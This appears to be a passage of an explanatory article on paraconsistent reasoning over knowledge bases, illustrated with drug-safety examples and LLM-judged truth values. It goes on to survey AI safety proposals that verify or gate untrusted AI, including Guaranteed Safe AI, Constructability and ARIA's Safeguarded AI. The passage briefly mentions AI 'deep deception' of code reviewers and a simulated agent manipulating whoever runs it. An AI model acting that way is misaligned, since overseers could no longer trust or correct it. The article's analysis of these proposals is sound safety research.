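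A hospital that trusts one source more can give it priority. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes using the reliability of facts to choose preferred repairs. If the hospital trusted its own records over the family doctor's, it would keep only the repair with warfarin and conclude that Ann needs INR tests.

All of this assumes that the rules are true and that one of the repairs is close to the facts. Ann may have stopped taking both drugs, in which case the warning that follows from every repair has no basis. Or a doctor may have deliberately given her both for a few days while switching her from one to the other, in which case the rule against taking both is the false entry and each repair discards a true fact.

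### Four truth values

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't entail every statement. In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed such a logic for computers that receive information from several sources. It gives each statement one of four values: "true" if the computer has been told only that it is true, "false" if told only that it is false, "both" if told that it is true and that it is false, and "neither" if told nothing about it.

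A conclusion follows if it is at least true (either "true" or "both") whenever all the premises are. If Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) has the value "both" and ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) has the value "false", then lines 1 and 2 of the proof and the entry ¬Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) are all at least true, but line 3 is false. The step to line 3, which has the form "A or B; not A; therefore B" (disjunctive syllogism), is therefore invalid, and this stops the explosion. *An Epimorphism between Fine and Ferguson's Matrices for Angell's AC* (Zach, 2021) gives the full truth tables.

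Giving up disjunctive syllogism blocks useful inferences even where there is no contradiction. If Ann's notes establish that she takes warfarin or apixaban, and a blood test shows that she doesn't take warfarin, a four-valued engine can't conclude that she takes apixaban. Resolution relies on the same kind of step, so it is unsound for this logic.

If an engine that tolerates contradictions reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B", as classical logic does, it can't infer B from the rule and A. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore read a rule as "whenever A is at least true, B is at least true". Forward chaining then works as before, but the engine can't use the rule to infer "not A" from "not B". For example, given that every NSAID raises bleeding risk and that a particular drug doesn't, the engine can't conclude that the drug is not an NSAID unless the designer adds the rule that a drug that doesn't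 raise bleeding risk is not an NSAID.

Adaptive logics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, recover some of these losses. They allow disjunctive syllogism provisionally and withdraw the result if a contradiction later turns up in the statements used to derive it. An engine using such a logic can therefore withdraw a conclusion mid-run, even though nobody has changed an entry. If it ran out of time, it might return a clearance that a longer run would have withdrawn.

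Bienvenu and colleagues prove that neither repairs nor four-valued logic is always more cautious than the other, even when the four-valued engine reports only statements that are "true" and not "both". Four-valued logic often takes less computation. For description logics of the if-then kind, its queries are no harder to answer than ordinary ones.

### A language model as a source of truth values

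Belnap's computer gets its information from people or databases. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use a language model instead in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2026), which extends a 2025 conference paper. The model judges whether basic statements such as "Valium is a sedative" are true, whereas other systems use a language model to translate text into formulas.

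The program asks the language model separately to verify and to refute each statement. It makes each request three times and takes the majority answer. A statement that the language model can verify but not refute is "true", and one that it can refute but not verify is "false". If it can do both, the value is "both", and if it can do neither, the value is "neither". Each request also has a third possible result for unusable replies, which makes nine values in all, but no such reply occurred in the benchmark tests. The program permanently stores the first value it gives a statement, so the value can't change in the middle of a proof.

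The logic, a relative of Belnap's called AC, already had a sound and complete proof procedure. Allen and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps both properties when a language model supplies the truth values. Any set of stored answers is an ordinary interpretation of AC, because an interpretation only has to give each basic statement a value, and any ordinary interpretation could occur as a set of stored answers. The two kinds of interpretation therefore validate the same inferences, so the existing soundness and completeness theorems still apply.

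### Accuracy and abstention

Allen and colleagues tested the two-request method on answers to questions from GPQA, which covers expert-level science, and SimpleQA, which covers general facts. Each test had 400 question-and-answer pairs, half of them with wrong answers. For comparison, the same language models also judged each answer with a single true-or-false question. The scores are averages of F1 for right and wrong answers, and they count only pairs that received a definite verdict:

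| Test and language models | One question | Two requests | Share with a verdict from two requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA, smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA, larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA, smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

The average gain was about 6 points, but the method gave no verdict on nearly half the pairs, while the single question gave one on almost all of them. The method also used about twice as much text and took nearly three times as long. Because the single-question judge could not abstain, the comparison doesn't show that asking for a refutation works better than some simpler way of skipping hard questions.

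The larger language models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and the smaller ones were GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. They came out between May 2024 and April 2025, and the tests took place in May 2025. All six are far behind the best language models of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the method would work now.

About 30% of the pairs received the value "both". Allen and colleagues attribute this value to real inconsistency in what the language model has learned, but the results also depended heavily on how the requests were worded. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o gave "both" for 6% of pairs when the requests were short and direct, and for 56% when longer prompts told it to look for supporting evidence in one request and to argue against the answer in the other. A language model that can argue either side on request may not have a settled contradiction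 in its knowledge.

### Ninety-two conflicts about drugs

The medication test used a knowledge base with 28 rules and 200 facts about drugs in 16 classes. Allen and colleagues made some of the rules false on purpose, such as "benzodiazepines are not addictive" and "NSAIDs are safe for the heart". Forward chaining derived 712 new statements from the 228 entries, and GPT-4o judged each of them. The program found 92 conflicts:

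| Conclusion in conflict | Number |
|---|---|
| an opioid is not addictive | 25 |
| an antipsychotic has no metabolic effects | 15 |
| a beta-blocker is safe in asthma | 11 |
| a benzodiazepine is not addictive | 11 |
| others, such as an antibiotic of the fluoroquinolone class being safe for children | 30 |

In the paper's examples, GPT-4o didn't contradict itself. The rules implied that Valium is not addictive, GPT-4o refuted this and could not verify it, and the program recorded the disagreement as a conflict. An ordinary consistency check would have missed the error, because the false rule contradicted nothing else in the knowledge base. Detecting such errors is an advantage over repairs, which can only resolve conflicts between entries. The run took less than 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

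The test demonstrates the method but doesn't give a detection rate, because Allen and colleagues don't count the false conclusions that raised no conflict. They call the example deliberately artificial, and the planted errors contradict well-known medical facts. A program without any special logic could have produced much the same list by asking GPT-4o about each of the 712 conclusions. The paraconsistent logic is needed to keep reasoning safely after a conflict appears, and Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoners to future work.

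The method also depends on meaningful names, because the program gives the language model the formula itself, such as "Nonaddictive(valium)". A formula about "compound7" would get the value "neither". "TakesWarfarin(ann)" most likely would too, since the model has no information about Ann. The model can check general medical claims, but it can check claims about a particular patient only if the program adds that patient's record to the request.

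### What is sound and complete

The title's claim is correct for the proof procedure, but Allen and colleagues state that their theorems don't concern the quality of the language model's answers. The theorems require only that each statement keeps its value, so they would hold even if the program tossed two coins for each statement and stored the results.

The working program also has a rule that adds the language model's verdicts to a proof. Those verdicts don't follow from the entries, so a proof that uses them is sound only if we count them as premises, in which case a false verdict is a false premise.

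The method can't detect an error in the knowledge base if the language model makes the same error. Suppose the knowledge base contains the false rule that a certain drug is harmless with warfarin, and the language model learned the same mistake from its training data. The model verifies the conclusion and fails to refute it, so the statement is labeled "true" and the program reports agreement. Mistakes that are common in print are the most likely to go undetected, and they may also be the ones rule writers are most likely to make.

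### What to do with "both"

Under the definition of entailment in AC, "both" counts as at least true. If a program approves every drug whose safety it has derived, it will therefore approve a drug that it has also derived to be unsafe. An approve-if-proved system needs a stricter test:

| Value of "this drug is safe for Ann" | Decision |
|---|---|
| true | approve |
| false | refuse |
| both | withhold approval and show a pharmacist the evidence on each side |
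| neither | withhold approval and look for more information |

A value of "both" or "neither" blocks the drug. With "both", the pharmacist can compare two specific claims and correct the wrong one, but with "neither", somebody has to find evidence. If the language model returned these values as often as it did in the benchmarks, pharmacists would have to review nearly half of all statements and might start approving them without looking.

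Before accepting a conclusion, the system should check that its value is "true" and that at least one justification for it contains no contested entries. The intersection of repairs applies this second test. Suppose the records contain both the claim that Ann is free of ulcers and its denial, and a rule clears a drug for anyone free of ulcers. The engine derives that the drug is safe for her. If the designers forgot to add a rule that the drug is dangerous for people with ulcers, nothing contradicts this conclusion, so its value is "true" even though it rests on a contested entry.

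## Proposals to make advanced AI safe through explicit knowledge

Some AI safety researchers want to use explicit knowledge beyond narrow jobs such as checking a prescription or a refund, to control far more capable AI systems, perhaps ones more capable than people. They disagree about what to write down. Some would make the whole decision-making program readable, others would write a description of the world and check an AI system's decisions against it, and one would produce only readable knowledge, without a program that makes decisions.

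### An expert system written by an untrusted network

Anyone who can check a mathematical proof can accept it from a source they don't trust, but most patients can't check medical advice. The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse has proposed a way to use an untrusted language model to produce advice people can trust. The model writes an expert system in readable code, people examine the code, and only the expert system advises patients.

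His example is an adviser that must never recommend homeopathy. Developers can train a language model not to recommend it and have testers try to make the model do so, but they can't try every prompt. With an expert system, they may be able to prove that no input leads to the recommendation. If the rules are plain Datalog, one run with an invented patient is enough to prove this, as in the earlier check for drugs that are both approved and unsafe.

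Such a proof covers only treatments classified as homeopathy in the entries. If the system can recommend "arnica 30C", a homeopathic pellet that is not classified as homeopathic in any entry, patients could get homeopathy even though the proof is valid. The language model that wrote the rules could easily have left out that classification, just as language models drop exceptions when they translate a refund policy.

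Skalse leaves open whether a readable program could do a complex job such as a chief executive's. He argues that if no such program exists, researchers can't fully interpret a network that does the job, because a full interpretation would amount to a readable program. Writing a new program may be easier than interpreting the network, since the program doesn't have to copy the network's internal structure. That is a good reason to prefer his plan to full interpretability, but both could be impossible.

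### Building AI by code review

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose building entire AI systems as readable code. A language model submits each change as a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to a software project, and the change is added to the code only after tests and reviews by people and other language models. If a program for screening job applications began to mark down women, a reviewer could find the responsible code and remove it without retraining anything.

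Their best evidence that readable programs can be powerful is Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Their own, more modest prototype recognises flowers in photographs by combining tiny networks for petals, flower centres, leaves and stems. It reached 76% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%, while a single network of similar size reached 92%. Replacing the petal network with one trained separately caused no noticeable loss, which suggests that the parts work as separate modules.

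Segerie and Gédéon favor readable code over proofs because they expect it to be far easier to produce and distrust proofs that depend on a detailed model of reality. Safety then depends on the code's reviewers. They estimate that encoding what a person could learn in 20 years, at one concept a minute, would take 100 million lines of code, about as much as macOS. A person reading one line a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 14 years to read it all, so language models would have to do most of the reviewing. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that they can neglect "deep deception" by AI systems, and concede that their case for safety is weaker than their case for feasibility.

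### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would let the AI system remain an unreadable network and check what it proposes to do. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

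The world model and the specification together act as a knowledge base, and the verifier acts as the inference engine. If the AI system can act only with the verifier's approval, its actions are governed by an approve-if-proved rule. The guarantee depends on the world model, just as a sound engine's conclusions depend on the entries in its knowledge base.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. A world model could be a black-box simulator, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or, more ambitiously, a simplification of physics with a proof that it covers every possible behaviour. Verifiers are ranked from 0 to 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least calculate how much of the space of possibilities it has yet to test. At level 9, the true probability of failure never exceeds the verifier's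 figure.

Nobody can predict people exactly, so the world model may specify a range of things they might do, and the verifier has to check that an action is safe for all of them. A system choosing a painkiller for Ann wouldn't need to predict whether she will drink alcohol that evening, but the drug would have to be safe either way. The system will refuse harmless actions more often as the range gets wider.

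The world model may also be wrong. If the chance of that is at most ε at each step, a plan with a safety proof for n steps is safe with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. Suppose a power-grid controller makes one decision a second. To be 99% sure of a safe day, its operators need ε to be no more than about one in 8.6 million. The verifier can't determine ε, and in a new situation there may be no data from which to estimate it.

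Some specifications are much easier to write than others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with tasks such as securing a computer so that, provably, nobody can log in without the right credentials. But they also list a medical adviser that must diagnose diseases precisely and is checked against a model of the human body. They warn that a measurable stand-in for "harm" can fail once an AI system optimises for it. A system that searches for plans until one passes the verifier may likewise find a plan that passes only because the world model is wrong.

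### A world model without an agent

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) is a plan to produce a readable world model that has no goals and takes no actions. People would study it to learn, for example, how to enhance human intelligence or align AI.

Ruthenis argues that people can understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells, because the world really has such layers. If so, the shortest complete description of a large dataset would use those layers, stating each shared pattern only once. A program could search for that description, measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. The search would favor new concepts built in small steps from familiar ones over neural networks, because a description that used a network would have to list every weight.

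The plan needs ways to learn abstractions from examples, recognise them when they reappear in a different form, and assemble suitable data. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed but has only preliminary ideas for assembling the data, and optimistically expects the project to take three to five years.

Very short programs are often hard to read, which Ruthenis expects to fix with practical adjustments. Commenters had a more basic doubt about whether knowledge can be separated from goals. One pointed out that there are countless facts to discover even about wrinkles in shirts, so a learner needs goals to decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis replied that people could make those choices by selecting the data. Another commenter argued that an accurate model of the world has to include the agents in it, and that a simulated agent might try to manipulate whoever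 runs the simulation. Ruthenis suggested modelling only biology or physics, but the commenter answered that agents also influence which observations people record.

### What the proposals assume

| Proposal | Assumptions about inference | Assumptions about truth, coverage or readability |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse's expert system | A prover can check the program for every input. | The language model writes true rules without dangerous gaps, and people can understand them. |
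| Constructability | Tests and reviews catch faulty steps, without proofs. | The code divides into understandable parts, and reviewers notice harmful ones. |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The verifier is sound, and strong enough to approve useful plans. | The world model covers every relevant effect, and the specification matches what people mean by "safe". |
| Standalone world model | People can work out what they need from the model. | The shortest description is true and readable, and a program can find it. |

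AI systems have become very good at finding proofs that a small program can check, so the assumptions about inference are now easier to accept than the rest. Critics mostly dispute the other assumptions.

### Whether there are rules for the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that biology has no complete set of rules that could be expressed in symbols. Even space engineers prove much less than Guaranteed Safe AI would require. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. This did not guarantee a safe landing, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

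Living things are even harder to simulate. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation must also start from the body's actual state, and mapping about a millionth of one human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers can design things to be provably safe without simulating every atom. For example, bridge builders follow rules whose limits they know, and an AI system could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design obeys those rules. Omohundro added that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday conditions. Others objected that nobody can calculate most everyday phenomena from that theory, so engineers still rely on rules based on measurements.

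A proof that a design follows the rules shows that it is safe only if the rules are good enough. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Proving that an 1870s bridge followed the rules of its time would not have shown that it was safe. Rules for containing a new kind of AI may be closer in reliability to those early bridge-building rules than to modern ones.

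In the same discussion, a supporter of verified software pointed out another difficulty. Programmers can hope to prove that a program will always do what its specification requires, even under attack. But proving that it will never harm anything else is a much larger version of the qualification problem, because they would need to describe every way it could do so, including by triggering an undiscovered bug in someone else's database.

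Proofs are likely to protect computers from hostile AI long before they can show that an AI system is harmless. Omohundro mainly wants this protection. He proposes infrastructure that refuses any request from an AI system unless it comes with a proof that the request obeys set rules. For instance, a DNA synthesiser could refuse to make the pathogens on a list, but refusing to make any harmful DNA would require knowledge of biology that nobody has.

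### Whether a world model only moves the problem

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. He objects that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Smith made a similar point about correctness proofs in 1985. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying particular threats.

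Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is persuasive, since critics can challenge an assumption more easily when they can read it. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself rely on accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a network may predict well enough to succeed at its own plan without anyone being able to turn its predictions into a model that people can audit, or one that covers all the side effects.

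### Whether readable programs can compete

Hatfield-Dodds also expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The reason can be seen in chess, where a strong program may favour an odd feature of a position only because players with that feature win more often. A commenter on Skalse's proposal suggested mixed programs as a compromise. A language model could write a thousand small functions that detect features such as pawns in front of the king, and a neural network could weigh them. The network could then be smaller, leaving less to interpret.

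Skalse accepted rules that work only on average, such as solving a maze from the end, as long as people understand what the rules do. Another commenter doubted that this approach would scale to tasks such as judging the mood of a text, where a large set of special-case rules might fail as often as a trained network, though the failures would be easier to understand.

Hatfield-Dodds notes that someone can turn even a successful tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and having a robot carry out the answer. The same could happen to Ruthenis's world model. Ruthenis accepts that the methods for building it would be dangerous to publish and would share them only with trusted people.

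### World models that machines have written

So far, researchers have tested machine-written world models mostly in games. In Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, a language model watches less than a minute of play and writes hundreds of short Python programs. One might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another how fast the player moves left. The system combines their predictions by the formula

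p(next observation) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(next observation)^θᵢ

where pᵢ is the prediction of program i and θᵢ is its weight. Fitting the weights to the recorded play gives less influence to bad programs, and the system deletes those with very low weights.

For the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, this produced more than 4,000 lines of code. On 1,000 test frames, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes a single program. A planner using the model reached the game's first key in five of nine attempts, while a standard learning algorithm never reached it in 20 million steps. In Pong, the planner lost by about 12 points on average, while the standard algorithm lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million.

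PoE-World still needed people to connect its symbols to the screen. It starts from a list of objects and their positions, and the program that extracts this list was so unreliable that Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for each game.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, used a survival game with more randomness. Their system, OneLife, explores the game once, with no goals or rewards from the researchers, and writes laws, each with conditions for when it applies and the changes it makes. It did better than a version of PoE-World on 16 of 23 scenarios. But when choosing among possible next states, including impossible ones, it ranked the true state first only 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the PoE-World version and 8.5% for random guessing.

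In three scenarios, OneLife also correctly predicted which of two plans would work better. Ranking plans correctly is enough for choosing between them but may not be enough for enforcing a safety limit. In one scenario, a player who made a sword before fighting zombies did 2.0 points of damage per second, and one who fought at once did 1.0. OneLife predicted 2.03 and 1.67. A rule that approved only plans predicted to do at least 1.5 would therefore wrongly approve the second plan if it used the learned model's predictions.

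*CASSANDRA* (2026) describes both systems as untested in complex environments with randomness, although Khan and colleagues chose their game partly for its randomness. In a more recent approach, a coding agent writes and revises the model as it plays. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested this on 25 unfamiliar games and found preliminary evidence that it is promising. The agent checks its Python model against everything it has observed, simplifies it, and uses it to plan. A model can pass that check and still be wrong about a move the agent has never tried. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as attractive because they put the world model into code that people can inspect and test separately from the language model.

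### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme first directed by Dalrymple with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

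ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it was changing the programme because AI had advanced faster than expected. It cancelled the programme's work on developing specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now an adviser. Her revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority.

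This approach suits software better than medicine because a program's behaviour follows from code that the verifier can read. In an earlier American programme, the seL4 microkernel, an operating system core that has a correctness proof, withstood sustained attacks by testers, including when it ran on a crewed helicopter.

As of early December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles and must state their assumptions about attackers. A separate team will attack each verified system, which can expose false assumptions that checking the proof would miss. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its earlier cybersecurity call. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

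Ammann accepts part of the critics' case. As AI systems take over the search for proofs, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the programme is also developing ways for people to examine these. Dickson had asked how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use, and Ammann lists this as an open problem. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, she expects that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness.
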